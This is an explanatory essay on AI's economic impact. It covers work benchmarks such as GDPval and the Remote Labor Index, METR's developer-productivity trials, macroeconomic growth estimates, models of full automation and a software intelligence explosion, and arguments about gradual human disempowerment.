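Usage data show which tasks people choose to give AI. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI can do a wider range of work, whether or not people already use it for that work. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A task took an expert seven hours on average.

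For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, did so only 13.7 percent of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. Two human graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

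In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2. Much of the later testing compares models with each other. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1,890 points, a relative rating that doesn't measure how often the model matches a professional.

GDPval leaves out much of what a job involves. Each task comes with full instructions and all the necessary files, and the model gets one attempt. At work, people often have to find out what the task is, talk to colleagues and use software that outsiders can't access. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded such work, along with manual labour, and found that models did worse when given less context.

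Tests closer to paid work give much lower figures. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeds only if human judges consider its work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, about double the rate of Opus 4.8. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks at Epoch AI, the research group that Mechanize's founders had left, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models are improving quickly on all of these tests, but doing a specified task well is still easier than doing the job it came from.

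### The METR trials

Neither usage records nor tests of finished work show how much time a person saves. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tried to measure this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

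Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they perhaps used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of their suggestions. The tools also lacked context that experienced contributors knew but had not written down. Inexperience with the main tool, the code editor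 Cursor, seems a weaker explanation, because developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't.

An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished 56 percent faster with AI, but their task was to build a simple web server from scratch. This is compatible with METR's result, which METR warned against applying to new or unfamiliar projects. METR's more lasting finding is that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which casts doubt on productivity figures based on self-reports.

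*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and AI now appeared to save them 18 percent of their time, compared with 4 percent for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low.

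Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in METR's trial, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably made refusals more common. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also admitted holding back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much this matters. Using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, it arrives at a speed-up of about 20 percent, compared with 6 percent in the data as a whole.

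METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a newer design that gave every participant AI, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from one generation of AI over another on a single task with an easily measured goal, so it can't be compared with the 19 percent slowdown. But it suggests that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to current tools.

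Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The difference would make sense if people use AI for things that are quick to make but not very important, such as an interactive chart they wouldn't otherwise have made. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

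### Acemoglu's estimate of growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI's gains on individual tasks might raise total factor productivity. This is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of technical progress. He started from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. Under this theorem, when one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. If a task makes up 1 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1 percent.

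Acemoglu's estimate is the product of four numbers. The last column of the table shows the result with much higher values, which are purely illustrative.

| Input | Acemoglu | Higher values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of that work profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 50% |
| Labour's share of total costs | 54% | 54% |
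| **Rise in productivity over ten years** | **0.7%** | **5.4%** |

Acemoglu then lowered his estimate to about 0.5 percent because the experiments behind it used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many real tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

The second input is probably the most out of date. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom system. A firm can now rent a general model by the month and apply it to many tasks, which makes small uses worthwhile. The 27 percent saving is the average of two experiments with early tools, one on writing tasks and the other the study of customer-support agents behind the 14 percent figure. METR's respondents reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value in the same time, which would mean a saving of 29 to 50 percent. But they were volunteers, and people in METR's first trial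 were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The exposed share has very likely risen too, since agents can now carry out long tasks that a 2023 chatbot could not. The fourth input has little to do with AI progress so far.

Even the higher values add only about half a percentage point a year. That would be a considerable gain for a rich country, but far from the explosive growth that some models predict. Such growth would require AI to do something this calculation leaves out, such as speeding up invention. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* also builds its model of the American economy in 2030 from tasks. In its scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range when growth is up to about twice the normal rate, and knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only when growth is faster than any on record.

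### Why adoption may stay slow

Acemoglu assumes that companies will adopt AI wherever it is profitable within ten years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this could take decades, however capable the models become. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, getting people and firms to use them, and reorganising work around them. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, regulation and the need for proven reliability slow adoption further. Narayanan and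 Kapoor also point out that counting users exaggerates adoption. Around 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

The best reply is that companies need to rebuild less for AI than they did for electricity. An agent can work with the files and programs a company already has, and it can help write the software that connects it to them. If established firms reorganise slowly, new ones designed around AI can take their customers. Anthropic is an example of how far this can go. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Staff were writing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts per person.

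But at the same company, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become a bottleneck, an input that cannot be sped up and so limits the whole process. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found something similar by comparing 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the gain did not fully carry over to the firms' software output or to employment. When programmers used agents, colleagues spent longer checking each code change and sent more changes back for revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) also describes developers who write much more code with AI without a proportionate increase in the software they release.

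Adoption is also still uneven. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that American states would need another five to nine years to reach roughly equal use of Claude per person, up from its previous estimate of two to five. The gap between countries widened slightly. In the June survey, 86 percent of about 9,700 regular Claude users said AI made them faster. Surveying regular users selects for enthusiasts, however, and a faster worker adds to a company's output only if the people who check, approve and sell the work can keep up.

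## Models of full automation and an intelligence explosion

Acemoglu's calculation leaves out an economy that can manufacture its own workforce and AI that takes over the work of improving AI. Other researchers modelled both in 2025.

### The loop in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI investment and economic growth reinforce each other. Three of its authors announced Mechanize a month after the paper's release.

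The loop starts with investment in chips and in research that makes chips and software more efficient. Together these determine effective compute, the computing power for training and running AI, adjusted for better software. Some of this compute trains models, and those trained with more of it can do more of the economy's tasks. The rest runs copies of those models as "digital workers", while people do the tasks that AI can't yet do. Output rises, and part of the increase buys more chips.

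Full automation speeds up growth because labour is normally the one input that money can't multiply. A factory owner who doubles the machines but not the staff gets much less than double the output, and a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. If machines can do the work, the economy can invest its output in more labour as well as more equipment. Suppose $100 worth of machines and digital workers produces $50 of goods a year, and the economy reinvests 40 percent of that. The stock then grows by 20 percent a year before wear and tear, and output grows with it.

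Tasks that AI can't do yet act as bottlenecks, but growth in the GATE model can still pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe this result as surprising in *AI and explosive growth redux*. During automation, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent. The default run gives 23 percent for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Even when they added uncertain investors, underfunded research and workers who can't change jobs together, the model gave 12 percent growth once AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

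*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, puts the odds of the 2027 figure at about one in a thousand. Output would have to rise by over a fifth within a year, on average across all sectors, including mining by hand. The paper traces the result to assumptions with little evidence behind them. One is the curve that converts compute into automated tasks, which by default reaches full automation at 10^36 operations of training, about a hundred billion times what GPT-4 needed, though better software counts towards the total. Another is the use of a single number for how easily any task can substitute for any other, so that trimming hedges can replace driving buses as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it. Even with the most pessimistic settings, the online version of the model gave growth of about 10 percent in 2030.

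In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of chips and software and recommended publication. But he thought its conclusions might be fragile if the relation between people and AI changed over time, for example if an AI that starts as an analyst's assistant ends up supervising analysts. He also noted that the model leaves out new tasks that may appear as AI takes over old ones. Epoch acknowledges another limitation, which is that the model's digital workers can do physical tasks without robots.

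Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. GATE's assumption that a single planner makes the best investments for everyone has clearly failed. This planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that companies had promised for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Growth has not taken off either. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe AI's measured contribution to GDP as small and cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years.

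With 2027 a few weeks away, 23 percent looks out of reach. Because the investment never happened, this is evidence against the default settings more than against the loop. But Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why investors spend so much less than is optimal in the model. One possible reason is that investors see obstacles the model leaves out.

### The software loop

A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. It could happen before AI automates the wider economy. In a March 2025 paper for the research nonprofit Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that one could follow once AI can do all the work of AI researchers.

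Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the rate of research. But improvements also get harder to find. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/2), or 1.41, times as much effort as the last. Because research is also twice as fast, the doubling takes only 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 1 every doubling takes equally long, and at r = 0.5 each takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing. With r = 2 and a first doubling that takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years, so a realistic model needs a limit on software efficiency.

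In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) add such a ceiling and also slow the loop. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and progress depends on experiments as well as thinking. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply the exponent by a factor p, which they put at about 0.3. The table shows how long each doubling takes relative to the one before it, ignoring the ceiling.

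| Returns to research (r) | Simple loop (p = 1) | Davidson and Houlden (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.23 |

Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software. They double it because better training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with each larger generation of hardware, and finally to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. The starting estimate uses data on a different kind of AI, and the adjustments are partly guesswork and large enough to move r to either side of 1.

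Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher. They also assume that this initially makes software progress 8 times as fast (range 2 to 32). They estimate about a 60 percent chance that the intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten.

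Most of that jump comes from the initial speed-up. With the median values, software that used to double every three months would at first double every 11 days. The doubling time falls to just under ten days after eight doublings, then lengthens as software nears its ceiling and r drops below 1. Three years' worth of progress takes about ten months. If the initial speed-up is only twofold, the same progress takes about forty months, which is no faster than before. The size of the explosion therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, and estimates of it come largely from small surveys of AI researchers, five of whom gave answers between 2 and 20 for AI progress as a whole.

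### Whether chips hold research back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Economists use an elasticity of substitution to express how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can replace experiments, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Davidson and Houlden assume that it is exactly 1.

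Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken directly, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a software explosion possible. But models also grew, and a useful experiment may need to be nearly as large as the latest model. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. After adjusting for this, Whitfill and Wu get an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

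Whitfill and Wu's 27 yearly observations can't show which version is right. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which holds the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

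Writing for Epoch, Ho and Whitfill called for better evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power and see which shortage slows them more. Cunningham and colleagues consider this informative but expensive, and suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model, still leaves the compute bottleneck to future research.

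A bottleneck could also arrive late, so its strength matters more than whether it exists. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would still speed up software progress about thirtyfold at an elasticity of about 0.83.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch in March 2025, doubted that the software loop would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. They also argued that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work, because research accounts for a modest part of growth. They were about to found Mechanize, a company based on this argument.

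The supply of chips is unlikely to stay fixed. In its September 2025 projection for 2030, Epoch expected training runs to keep growing, with the biggest clusters of chips costing more than $100 billion and drawing gigawatts of power. It also expected scientists in many fields to have AI assistants comparable to the coding assistants that programmers were already using. Research at AI companies has since moved faster than that comparison suggests.

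### How far AI speeds up AI research

Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in 2025, and his co-authors ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with an index that Epoch compiles from many tests. On past trends, making algorithms about 15 percent more efficient raises the index by one point. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15 percent gain in efficiency takes about 15 percent more effort. AI progress can therefore sustain itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure is rising.

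The 9 percent figure relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which METR's first trial gives good reason to distrust. Other evidence also suggests gains. In the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, again based on staff members' own estimates. Another analysis found that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But code and computing are inputs to research, so these increases don't directly measure research progress. In tests of AI research, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging.

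The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making a training program run faster, but improve much less at work that is hard to score. Some of these gains are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AI research could then advance in spurts without much effect on GDP.

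### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that technology could advance explosively even without a software feedback loop. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. By their estimate, AI's research capacity grows about 25-fold a year, because companies expand the computing power for running models 2.5-fold and each unit does ten times as much work. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort begins to grow at roughly AI's rate.

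In their conservative case, there is no software feedback loop, training runs have stopped growing, and AI research effort rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into ten years, allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that more thinking will quickly produce new technology, because drug trials take time and chemists need laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design far better experiments, use simulations and reanalyse old data, and that rapid progress in mathematics or computer science could offset slow progress elsewhere. The last reply is weak because even a century's worth of progress in mathematics would do little for patients who need a new drug.

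A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives thinking a weight of 70 percent and physical inputs 30 percent, based on the share of wages in research spending. If laboratories stayed the same, a 600-fold rise in research effort would take about 9,000 times as much thinking, well within the conservative case. But this formula assumes an elasticity of 1. With the 0.83 from Forethought's compute example, ten million times as much thinking would raise research effort only about 260-fold. A 600-fold rise would also require the stock of laboratories and equipment to grow about two and a half times, which is possible in a decade but would take a great deal of construction.

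Forethought expects robots to do much of the work in an industrial explosion. They would mine materials, build factories and make more robots, so human labour would no longer limit production. Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated in 2025 that people working under AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The number of fully automated factories could then double about once a year, which would multiply industrial capacity a thousandfold in a decade. Microscopic machines might eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

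The yearly figure assumes that AI already does all the thinking and that robots can do the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to an extremely drunk person, though they expected better AI to fix that and mass production to cut the cost. Solar panels became more than 200 times cheaper as installed capacity grew over 100,000-fold, but that took almost fifty years. The estimate of days or weeks is much more speculative because it relies on comparisons with living cells and on technology nobody has built.

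### What happens to people

Full automation would remove one of the main reasons that governments and companies have for looking after people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose control of society as a result, without any AI seizing power. Governments educate people and listen to them partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Replacing people with cheaper AI may be sensible for each organisation, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors. But as more organisations do it, people lose influence across society. A company with hardly any employees can still lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that depends on that company's taxes has good reason to pass them.

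*The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares full automation with the resource curse in oil states. A government that gets most of its income from oil depends less on its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to pay for schools or share power. Norway avoided this partly because it had built strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The comparison is too mild in one respect, because even an oil state needs police, soldiers and clerks, who can refuse orders, and full automation would remove that check too.

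However, people have sources of power other than their labour. Most pensioners in rich democracies don't work, yet they vote, own property and receive a large part of public spending. An economy growing as fast as the one in the GATE model could also support everyone with a small share of its output. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and people staff the courts and ministries that protect pensioners' rights. Every democracy so far has needed its citizens' work. Norway's experience with oil wealth suggests that institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives, so the speed of automation matters as well as its extent.

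Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support people's incomes. Drago and Laine focused more on who controls the technology. They want AI that makes individual workers more productive and that people can run themselves. They also want stronger democratic institutions and technical defences against catastrophic misuse, which would give governments less reason to centralise control. Of these proposals, AI that helps workers is the hardest to make work economically, because an employer who can buy a complete replacement has little reason to pay for both a tool and a person to use it.
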